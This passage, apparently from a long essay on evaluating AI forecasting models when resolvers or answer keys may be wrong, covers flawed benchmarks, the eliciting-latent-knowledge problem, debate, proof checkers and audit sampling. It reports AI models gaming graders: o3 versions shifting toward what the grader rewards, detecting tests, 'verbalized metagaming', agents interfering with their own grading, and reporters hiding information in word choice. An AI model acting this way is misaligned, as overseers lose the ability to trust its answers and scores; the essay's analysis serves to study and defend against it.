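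Common training data can produce a similar majority even when every model reports honestly. It also undermines the self-resolving market's protection against lies. In the earlier table, Ana needs three independent checks after hers before an honest report earns more than a false one. Three copies of one model that read the same price check provide only one independent check, so her false 95% would again earn 0.34 instead of losing 0.21. An organiser who counts forecasters instead of independent sources would set k too low, and this mistake is easy to make when AI models share errors.

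Copies can also predict each other's answers almost perfectly. Under the truth serum, an answer that everybody gives and everybody predicts scores ln 1, or zero, whether it is true or false and no matter how many copies give it.

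## What happens when the AI knows more than the resolver?

Most methods that score forecasts without an outcome penalise a forecaster who correctly contradicts everyone else. A wrong answer key likewise penalises an AI model that answers correctly. This probably mattered little while models were weak, because they tended to fail the questions that experts also got wrong. It matters more now that some models make fewer mistakes than the people who write the keys.

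### Graders who were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the researchers then showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the humans had made the mistakes.

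The experts rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, which raised Astra's score from nearly 90%, or about 45 out of 50, to 49. They had therefore probably got four or five of their own problems wrong. The one remaining problem depends partly on a play on words. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now runs about one of his old papers a day through Astra and gets comments on nearly every one.

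Errors in an answer key lower the best model's score the most. If five of the 50 solutions were wrong, a perfect model would score 90%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems under the corrected key, so it would lose credit for two or three correct answers if the errors were spread at random. It would probably lose fewer, because the errors are likely to be in problems that experts find hard, and weaker models tend to fail those.

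The recheck covered only answers that differed from the key. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, the grader would have marked its answer correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Two solvers rarely reach the same wrong number by chance, but some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a shared mistake is possible.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks. On three of them, which draw on existing exercises and exams, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 supposed model errors to faulty questions, solutions or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The other three benchmarks consist of original questions by experts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on them after the review:

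| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

These increases aren't equally convincing. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers removed 86 of the original 202 questions. The model gave about 95 correct answers to the full set and about 91 to the remaining 116, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. That is fair if the removed questions were flawed, but the reviewers had looked only at questions on which all the model's attempts were marked wrong, so they couldn't find flawed questions that it had passed.

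The result for CMT-Benchmark is stronger evidence, since the reviewers kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. For CritPt, they had no access to the official solutions and worked out their own. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 CritPt questions they reviewed, before they changed any. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on all 70, about twice its official score. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but nobody can confirm which solutions are right without comparing the two sets.

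Coding benchmarks avoid human graders by running tests on a model's code, but people write the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, didn't solve them consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), although three experts had vetted each problem in 2024. One test, for example, required a function name that the task never mentioned. A programmer who solved every problem sensibly could therefore expect to score at most about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

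Some models passed the flawed tests anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task didn't mention. Programming skill alone would not have been enough to pass. The test rewarded knowledge of the expected answer over skill at programming, much as a false label rewards a forecaster for predicting the recorded outcome instead of the true one.

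Tests can also be too lenient. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed at least 75 of the broken tasks. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. An audit that looks only at failures will miss incomplete solutions that passed, and every correction it makes will raise the model's score.

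Flaws on this scale make it hard to rank the top agents. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, finds that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error in its tests.

### Saying what the grader would conclude

The physicists could check Astra's objections by redoing the calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what to do when people can't check what a model knows.

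"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan of action and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. In some of these plans the diamond stays safe. In others it disappears, but somebody has tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The two forecasts look the same, but to predict the second video correctly, the predictor must represent in some form that the camera would stop showing the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the predictor to reveal such information.

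An obvious approach is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People provide the training answers, using scenes simple enough for them to be sure. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and reports it.
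- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, because people judge the simple scenes correctly. When the camera shows a false picture that nobody could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. Nothing in training favours the direct translator, and any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training scenes, the human simulator matches all 1,000 of their answers and the direct translator matches 990.

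A similar problem can arise in forecasting, with a published figure in place of the video. To predict a dishonest statistics office's releases well, a model may have to track both real prices and the minister's interference. Suppose a developer then trains the model to say whether inflation really exceeded 10%, using answers from people who trusted the office. This training rewards the model for repeating the false figure, even if its internal calculations contain a better estimate.

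The comparison is inexact because a model that only makes forecasts can't heat a weather station's sensor. The vault system chooses actions, so its search for good-looking results can lead it to tamper with the camera. But the human simulator gives the wrong answer no matter who did the tampering.

Astra's replies to the physicists are mildly encouraging, because a model that only said what its graders would conclude should have accepted the physicists' solutions. But physics is a favourable case. Developers can train models on calculations whose answers they can check, but they can't check a model's answer about a price that a government has hidden.

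### Would more sensors help?

One repair is to install extra hidden cameras and let people see the pictures before they write the training answers. The predictor isn't trained to predict these cameras, so they may reveal tampering that the original camera missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that this could fail because training could produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the cameras and reports what a person would conclude from them. The simulator might detect the hidden cameras or infer their positions from people's past behaviour. It could also work without identifying the exact cameras, by estimating what each possible one would show.

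The extra cameras do make the human simulator more accurate, because the people it imitates have better evidence. In Argentina, people who compared the official price index with Cavallo's index of online prices would have concluded that inflation was far above the official rate, and a model trained to imitate them would have given the same answer. Neither the people nor the model would have detected a much smaller falsification.

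Another idea is to have a second AI design an experiment afterwards to reveal any tampering. But the experiment could itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing signs of a problem that never existed. Similarly, if an evaluator asked an AI to find fault with an honest statistics office, a capable model might build a persuasive case against a correct figure.

A possible defence is to trust only short experiments, on the assumption that faking evidence of tampering takes longer than uncovering real evidence. The Alignment Research Center describes a case where this fails, in which tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be revealed in N steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to reveal, which is easy to distinguish from tampering from scratch. But an elaborate attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 steps to reveal, longer than the simple attempt took to carry out, so the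 more elaborate tampering would look less suspicious.

The Alignment Research Center also held a contest for new ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and groups most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. One proposal was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI reconstruct the predictor's knowledge. A true account of the vault should be more useful for this than a human's mistaken one. But the reporter could hide the information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, while still giving people the answers they expect.

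These counterexamples are possibilities, and the center doesn't estimate how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even in the worst case. A forecast evaluator can accept a lower standard, but should still prefer two independent price indexes to one. The counterexamples mainly show that good answers to questions people can check don't guarantee good answers to the others.

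### Siding with the grader

A model could also learn to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

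When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same way as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest.

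| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded completion. In 14 other coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the later versions also tended to favor the grader over users or developers more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the model's preference changed much less, so training hadn't simply made it more responsive to documents in general.

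The size of the trend varied between evaluations. Models can also detect such a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want, which would hide the tendency. In a separate test, an openly available model trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, while the original model shifted by 33.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, at least in one training run. It doesn't show that a forecasting model would shift its probabilities towards what a biased resolver will record, because none of the experiments involved forecasting and a model trained afterwards to behave safely might act differently. To test this, researchers could give two copies of a forecaster opposite beliefs about whether its grader follows the statistics office or an independent price survey, then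 ask both about actual inflation. If the forecaster were estimating only actual inflation, both copies would give the same answer. If asked about the recorded outcome instead, they should give different answers, because the grader's choice of source would be relevant evidence.

In their written reasoning, models sometimes discuss how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming." AI agents have also interfered with their own grading.

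### Debate before a weaker judge

If a resolver can't tell whether a model is right, a second model might be able to point out the first one's mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as a structured dialogue between two agents that helps a judge evaluate claims. It works like an escalation game with arguments in place of bonds. Each side can attack the other's latest argument, and the judge rules on whatever they still dispute at the end. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can still choose the honest side.

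That hope is realistic for a long calculation, because the two sides can keep halving the disputed part until the judge has only one step to check, as in the OP Stack's dispute game.

In other arguments, the honest side may know the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the error is. Say a dishonest debater defends the official inflation rate with 100 claims about prices, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. The honest debater thinks each has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the conclusion is probably false. But if the judge can check only one claim, the honest debater has a 2% chance of picking a false one and will almost always appear to lose.

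Splitting the claims in half doesn't help here, because the honest debater can't tell which half to pursue. Each group of 50 claims has about a 64% chance of containing an error, and that chance falls with every further split. Somebody would have to check most of the claims to find the error, which could take more work than the judge or the honest debater can do. The dishonest debater didn't know where the error was either, and only needed to produce an argument too long to check.

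The judge could ask for a probability for each claim and for the conclusion. If the claims are independent, a consistency check would show that a debater who gives every claim 98% and the conclusion 95% is contradicting themselves. But the debater could reply that the claims are correlated, for example because they all come from one reliable survey. The judge would then have to decide whether the survey is reliable, which may be as hard as the original question.

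The physicists' experience with Astra somewhat supports the idea behind debate. They had missed errors in their own solutions but could confirm them once the model pointed them out. However, no second model argued for the human solutions, so this wasn't a full debate, and the judges were experts in the subject. Kota's experiment, in which AI resolvers read each other's reasoning, provides little evidence either way.

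Even a perfect debate about inflation would eventually reach a question the judge can't settle by logic, such as what a certain shop charged for bread in December. If both sides have only the statistics office's records, or if one side can forge a receipt, the debate only narrows down what somebody needs to go and check.

### Answers that a weak checker can verify

For a mathematical proof, the judge can be a simple program. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and it can do this without being able to find the proof itself. An AI therefore can't get an invalid proof accepted by sounding confident or by making the proof long. Length can overwhelm a judge in a debate, but it only adds to the checker's computing time.

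This makes it possible to evaluate models on problems no person has solved. *TheoPhysEval* mentions two that AI has settled, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", and formal proofs of both have been released. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each attempted 68 mathematical conjectures. GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved another with a counterexample, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third, but spent more than the $300 allowed. Its remaining attempts ended without a verified submission. The researchers didn't need an answer key, which couldn't exist for an open conjecture.

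A proof checker's weak point is the translation of the conjecture into its formal language, because a mistake there could let a valid proof of something else pass. Experts still have to review the translated statement, but it is short and should be much easier to review than a long proof. Requirements are harder to state for coding benchmarks. Their tests are also automatic, but they check a program only on selected cases, so they can reject a correct program or accept an incomplete one.

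### Which forecasting questions can a weaker resolver settle?

A resolver can settle a few forecasting questions with something close to a proof. If the question is whether anyone will publish the prime factors of a certain large number by 2030, the resolver can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give that number, even if an AI found them using mathematics that no person understands. This check can confirm only a yes. If nobody publishes the factors, the question resolves to no, even though an intelligence agency might have found them and kept them secret. A question about whether anyone will find the factors may therefore be harder to resolve.

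Many questions can only partly be checked this way. A blockchain can show that a certain account sent 32 bitcoins before midnight on 31 May, but the resolver needs evidence from outside the blockchain to establish that the account belonged to MicroStrategy. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not whether an AI or a person discovered it.

Other questions become easier to grade with time, because the resolver learns what the AI had worked out earlier. MicroStrategy disclosed its sale one day after the contract's deadline. Britain's statistics office took about two weeks to announce that its inflation figure was too high, and Enron eventually restated several years of earnings. If a model had given a high chance that Enron's true earnings for 2000 were lower than it had published, an evaluator who used the published figures would have marked the model down, while one who waited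 for the restatement could have given it credit.

If graders wait, developers may have replaced the model by the time its score arrives. Waiting helps only if the event leaves evidence that nobody with a stake in the answer controls. A company that hides its losses may eventually run out of cash, and its unpaid suppliers will notice. But nobody can go back and measure the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport on the afternoon of 15 April 2026. Anyone who doubts the station's reading has to rely on other records made at the time.

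Some questions depend on judgement however long the resolver waits. More photographs of Zelensky wouldn't have settled whether his outfit was a suit, and an AI that knew everything about tailoring could still disagree with a resolver about the ordinary meaning of the word. Whether inflation would have been lower under a different finance minister is even harder to resolve, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A capable model could probably make a better case than the resolver for either answer. If the resolver reads the model's arguments before ruling, the score may partly measure how persuasive the model is.

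Better wording can turn some of these into questions that later events can settle. "Will there be a permanent peace with Iran?" could become "Will both governments sign an agreement by June, and will neither attack the other in the following year?" Grading the new version still requires trustworthy reports of any attacks, and a truce that collapsed after thirteen months would count as a success. A model that correctly predicted the collapse would score badly for giving the new question a low probability, even though it predicted the course of the conflict better than a model that forecast a lasting peace.

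## How should an evaluation guard against false outcomes?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two AI models forecasts better, and plans to ask both 500 questions that will resolve within a year. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 500 carefully at that rate would take about 108 hours. Questions where the published record is false would take much longer, because somebody has to find better evidence. The evaluator will therefore have to accept most outcomes unchecked, but can choose questions whose outcomes are hard to falsify and check the outcomes that would most distort the comparison if they were false.

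### Screening the questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, AI agents rated each draft question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether another agent could resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, though human experts still judged 12 of 149 sampled questions to be flawed. None of the ratings considered who would gain from a false answer. Selecting questions that are easy to resolve may even favour those about official reports, because a named report is easy to look up.

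An evaluator can add two ratings: who gains from a false outcome, and how many independent sources could reveal it. Here are rough ratings for five of FutureSearch's questions about late 2025:

| Question | Who might gain from a false answer | Who else would know | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a US agency record at least three solar flares of the strongest class? | Hardly anybody | Other countries' observatories | Low |
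| Will Spain's ten-year bond yield end the year below France's? | Some bond traders | Every bank that trades the bonds | Low |
| Will at least eight F-16 fighters have arrived in Bulgaria? | Bulgaria's government | The manufacturer, and aircraft enthusiasts with cameras | Medium |
| Will Guatemala's forensic institute count more homicides than a year earlier? | A government that promised safer streets | The police, who also work for the state, and local reporters | High |
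| Will US Customs and Border Protection report seizing at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in November? | The agency | Hardly anybody outside the government | High |

Newspapers that reprint the same press release count as one source. The ratings can also go out of date. Most of the money bet on the missile at Beit Shemesh seems to have come in after Emanuel Fabian published his report, so the evaluator should check again when the question resolves whether anyone has opened a market on the same fact.

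A single source shouldn't resolve too many questions. In the ForecastBench count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, the conflict database ACLED supplies about half of the 6,402 questions, so a change in how it counts protests could affect all of those. Metaculus has proposed giving related questions less weight, because they provide less information about skill. Each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of

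log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

For 15 questions, that is a weight of 0.25 each, or 3.75 in total. One false report that changed all 15 outcomes would then distort the scores about as much as four false outcomes on unrelated questions. Weighting also affects the ranking. On an early leaderboard from 2024, it moved one bot from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th.

### Asking about the event and the report

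For questions with a medium or high risk, the evaluator can ask for separate probabilities for the event and for the official report of it. The simplest way is to ask for all four combinations. In the running example of inflation, a model might answer:

| | Office reports more than 10% | Office reports 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeds 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Inflation doesn't exceed 10% | 0% | 20% |

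Adding across the first row gives an 80% chance of high inflation, and adding down the first column gives a 40% chance that the office reports it. The evaluator can grade the 40% forecast against the published figure but needs other evidence to grade the 80% forecast.

The evaluator can also use the answers to decide where to look for that evidence. This model's answers imply that the office would hide high inflation half the time. If several models' answers imply the same about one country's office, the evaluator has a reason to check that country first. Their agreement doesn't prove that the office lies, since the models may all have been trained on the same articles about an untrustworthy government.

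Asking twice doesn't create twice as many independent questions. For most low-risk questions the two probabilities would be almost identical, and one is enough.

### Rules to fix before anyone forecasts

Metaculus recommends committing to a scoring method before collecting data, because an evaluator who knows the results can usually find a method that supports the conclusion they prefer. The same applies to choosing which source to rely on when sources conflict. If an evaluator decides whether to trust a statistics office only after seeing which model would benefit, readers have no reason to trust the ranking.

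A rule for the inflation question might be to accept the official figure unless two independently collected price indexes both fall on the other side of 10% from it by at least three percentage points. If Argentina had had two such indexes at about 20%, this rule would have rejected an official figure of 8%. A smaller margin would reject more false figures, but also some honest ones. The rules should also state what happens if a source publishes nothing, and whether evidence that appears after the deadline counts. Late evidence should count when the question is about an event, such as MicroStrategy's Bitcoin sale.

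The Brier score is a safer choice for the main ranking than a logarithmic score, because it limits the effect of any one outcome. Changing one outcome can't shift the difference between two forecasters' total Brier scores by more than 2. Under a logarithmic score, there is no limit. In Metaculus's 2024 contest, a bot gave a 1% chance that a question about a music award would resolve to yes, and it lost 383 points when the question did. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless advise publishing both scores, along with a measure of calibration.

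The amount of money bet on the outcomes is harder to control. To prevent copying, Metaculus tries to ask bots questions whose probabilities they can't look up on another site, and hides the forecasts while a question is open. Questions that appear nowhere else also attract fewer bets. An evaluator could go further by publishing only a hash of the questions and rules, then revealing the text after resolution. Outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed the text, but they couldn't point out a badly worded question in time to fix it. A secret question about the temperature in Paris would also still be vulnerable to tampering if gamblers were betting on the same weather station. Using the median reading from several stations would help more.

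Finally, a program should save copies of each source at the deadline, a day later and a week later. The false Russian advance had disappeared from the Institute for the Study of War's map by the next morning, so comparing the deadline copy with later ones would have shown that something was wrong. The deadline copy alone would have preserved only the false version.

### How many false outcomes would change the winner?

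Once the questions have resolved, the evaluator can test how fragile the ranking is. If two models gave probabilities p and q, changing the recorded outcome of that question shifts the gap between their average Brier scores by

2|p − q|/n,

where n is the number of questions. Suppose one model leads by 0.005 over 500 questions, and the two differ by 25 percentage points on the contested ones. Each changed outcome shifts the gap by 2 × 0.25/500 = 0.001, so five of them erase the lead.

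An attacker would choose questions where the models disagreed more. If the leader gave 95% to an event that happened and its rival gave 5%, changing that outcome would shift the gap by 0.0036, and two such changes would reverse the ranking. To find the fewest changes that would erase the lead, the evaluator lists the questions on which the leader did better, sorts them by the difference between the two forecasts, |p − q|, and changes outcomes from the top until the lead is gone. Repeating this with only the high-risk questions shows whether plausible corruption could have decided the result. It's also worth changing all the outcomes from one source together, since a single lie may affect them all.

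In FutureSearch's experiment on breaking questions into smaller ones, the extra research improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions. If the forecasts made with and without that research differed by 25 percentage points on each affected question, nine false outcomes would be enough to erase the improvement. The company's own check found wrong yes-or-no answers at a rate that implies about ten in 500 questions. But if each error were equally likely to help either set of forecasts, all ten would have to favour the extra research to produce an improvement that large, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. The two sets probably also differed by less than 25 points on most questions, since the same model made both, so most errors would have had a smaller effect. Honest errors in the recorded outcomes are therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

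Corruption is more dangerous than random error because its errors can all push the result in the same direction. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) examined a public ranking of chatbots, using 57,477 votes in which people had compared two models' answers. Reversing three carefully chosen votes, or deleting five, changed which model came first, while reversing or deleting 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) likewise found that removing 0.003% of the data could change the winner on a popular platform.

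These results partly reflect near-ties at the top of the ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to hold after allowing for statistical uncertainty, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. An attacker therefore gains much less from a few false outcomes if the evaluator treats a narrow lead as a tie.

### Correcting scores with an audit sample

The sensitivity test shows how many false outcomes it would take to change the ranking, but not how many there are. To estimate the actual number, the evaluator draws 100 of the 500 questions at random and asks an auditor to resolve them again from better evidence. The evaluator should draw them after the outcomes are recorded, so that a dishonest resolver can't know which answers the auditor will check. The auditor shouldn't see the recorded outcomes or the models' forecasts.

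Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of doubtful ones. Their doubtful measurements are predictions by a machine-learning model, but recorded outcomes can play the same part:

corrected score = average recorded score on all questions + average of (audited score − recorded score) in the sample.

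The forecaster who always says 80% has a recorded score of 0.40 when events happen 80% of the time and half of those events are recorded as not happening. In the sample, the auditor changes about 40 of the 100 outcomes from no to yes, and each change lowers the score on that question from 0.64 to 0.04. The average difference across the sample is about −0.24, so the corrected score is about 0.16, which matches the true score.

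The result is uncertain because a different sample would contain a different number of errors. The differences are −0.60 for 40% of questions and zero for the rest, so their standard deviation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.29. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error near 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.22. Adding thousands of unaudited questions wouldn't narrow the interval much. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, whose extra verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from a small human sample.

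This method works in a case where surrogate scoring failed, in which the rival forecaster knew which countries would hide high inflation before an election. The rival's recorded score is 0.08, and the audit would find an average difference of about 0.40, which gives the true score of 0.48. The method works however the errors relate to the forecaster's knowledge, because the audit measures their effect on that forecaster's own score.

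Evaluators can also use the same audit for every model, because a forecasting question has the same outcome whoever forecasts it. The human marks in Fiedler's study of AI judges cannot be reused this way.

When the records are very bad, using them can make the estimate less precise. In the example, the 100 audited questions alone give a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.03 for the corrected score. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the recorded scores a weight, λ, between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (use the formula above). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance. Here the best weight is about 0.27, which lowers the standard error only to 0.022. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the sample, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that with small samples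 this helps only if the recorded and audited values are correlated strongly enough.

More accurate records help more. If only one yes in 20 were wrongly recorded as a no, so that 4% of outcomes were wrong, the full correction would have a standard error of about 0.017. Without the records, the evaluator would have to audit about 190 questions to match that precision.

Even so, a random audit of 100 questions can't rule out that false outcomes produced a lead of 0.005. If the dataset contains exactly five false outcomes, the audit will miss all of them about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would have to audit about 225 questions, which would take about 49 hours. It takes less time to check the questions that matter most to the ranking, such as the 25 on which the leader gained the most over its rival. The evaluator should also check the rival's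 25 biggest gains, because otherwise every correction would shrink the lead. The evaluator can't average these hand-picked questions in as if they were part of the random sample.

The random sample can still favour risky questions if the evaluator adjusts for it. With 100 high-risk and 400 low-risk questions, the auditor might check half of the high-risk ones and one in eight of the low-risk ones. Each difference found then counts twice if the question is high-risk and eight times if it is low-risk.

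### When the auditor uses the same source

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the small set of measurements is trustworthy. Suppose instead that the auditor checks each inflation question by looking up the statistics office's figure again. All 100 audited outcomes match the record, so the average difference is zero and the corrected score is still 0.40. The 95% interval, about 0.37 to 0.43, is half as wide as the one from the honest audit, but the true score of 0.16 is far below it.

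The audit needs a record that the suspected liar doesn't control, such as supermarket prices for inflation or witnesses' tally sheets for an election. A second auditor who reads the same figure won't help. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking an AI judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated, and the same is true of people who share a source.

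That kind of evidence takes far longer than 13 minutes to gather. An evaluator may have time to gather it for only 20 of the 50 high-risk questions in the sample. Drawing those 20 at random and accepting a wide interval would be better than checking all 50 against the suspect source. If some questions have no independent record, the evaluator can still grade forecasts of what the official report would say, but should leave forecasts of the event itself ungraded.

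### Voiding questions and dropping topics

Voiding a question is reasonable when its wording has no clear answer, but a dispute over the outcome shouldn't be enough. If it were, anybody who could start a dispute could delete an outcome they didn't like. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to FutureSearch.

Deleting a question removes the difference between the two models' scores on it, which can change the comparison nearly as much as falsifying the outcome. Suppose the leader gave a 30% chance to an unlikely event, its rival gave 5%, and the event happened. The leader's Brier score is 0.49 and the rival's is 0.90, so deleting the question takes 0.41 from the leader's total advantage. Falsifying the outcome would take 0.50. A lead of 0.005 over 500 questions is a total of 2.5, so seven deletions of this kind would reverse it. At Polymarket's usual bond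 of about $750, seven disputes would cost at most $5,250, and nothing if they succeeded. The questions most worth deleting for this purpose are those with surprising outcomes, which are also the most likely to cause arguments.

A government can have the same effect by publishing nothing. FutureSearch's expert decided that three of 100 questions should be annulled, all because a source didn't provide the necessary data. In one case, the US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The shutdown wasn't intended to affect the benchmark, but a minister who expected bad figures could deliberately delay them.

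An evaluator can often avoid voiding by scoring the disputed questions both ways. With ten disputed questions and differences of 25 points, the gap between the models varies by at most 0.010, depending on how the disputes come out. If the same model leads at both ends of that range, nobody has to settle them. Another option is for a panel to state how likely it is that the event happened. If the panel says 70%, a forecast of s scores

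0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s²,

which is lowest at s = 0.7. This keeps the question in the dataset without pretending that its outcome is certain. It does give the panel's opinion a direct influence on the score, so the panel should decide before seeing the forecasts.

Dropping whole topics that are easy to corrupt creates a different problem, because it can remove most of the questions on an important subject. In the ForecastBench count, 3,353 of the 6,402 questions concern security and defence. Without ACLED's questions, only 133 of the remaining 3,182 do. The benchmark would be safer from governments that hide protests, but it would barely test whether a model understands conflict, one of the subjects where good forecasts are most valuable.

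Removing one type of question can also change whether AI systems or people come out ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026, but that none ranked above them on market questions until July. An evaluator who dropped the market questions in May because they distrusted Polymarket's rulings would have announced a tie while people were still ahead on questions about one-off events. It would be better to keep the questions whose recorded outcomes are more likely to be false, report their scores separately, and focus the audit on them.

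### Resolving the questions again later

Developers rarely correct a benchmark's answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) finds that they freeze the labels at release, and that errors carry over into later benchmarks that reuse them. Freezing the outcomes of forecasting questions means ignoring evidence that appears after the deadline, such as Enron's restated earnings.

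The evaluator could resolve the questions again after a month and after a year. If there isn't time to recheck all of them, a random sample is better than only the ones people complain about, since the people who complain are mostly those who lost. The published dataset should give each outcome a version number, saved copies of the sources, and a short explanation of any change. Other researchers could then find a mistake without repeating all the work, and anyone who had copied the old outcomes could see which ones to replace.

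Later evidence isn't always better, because a government can replace an accurate figure with a false one, and gamblers may still be pressing a reporter to change a story. An evaluator should therefore change a recorded outcome only for a specific reason, such as a corrected calculation or a previously unseen document, and not just because a newer number appears on the same web page. The evaluator should also show the original ranking next to the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the changes affected the ranking.

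Resolving the questions again also shows how often each kind of source was wrong, and whether the questions rated high-risk had more false outcomes than the others. If they didn't, the next evaluation needs a different way of choosing what to check.
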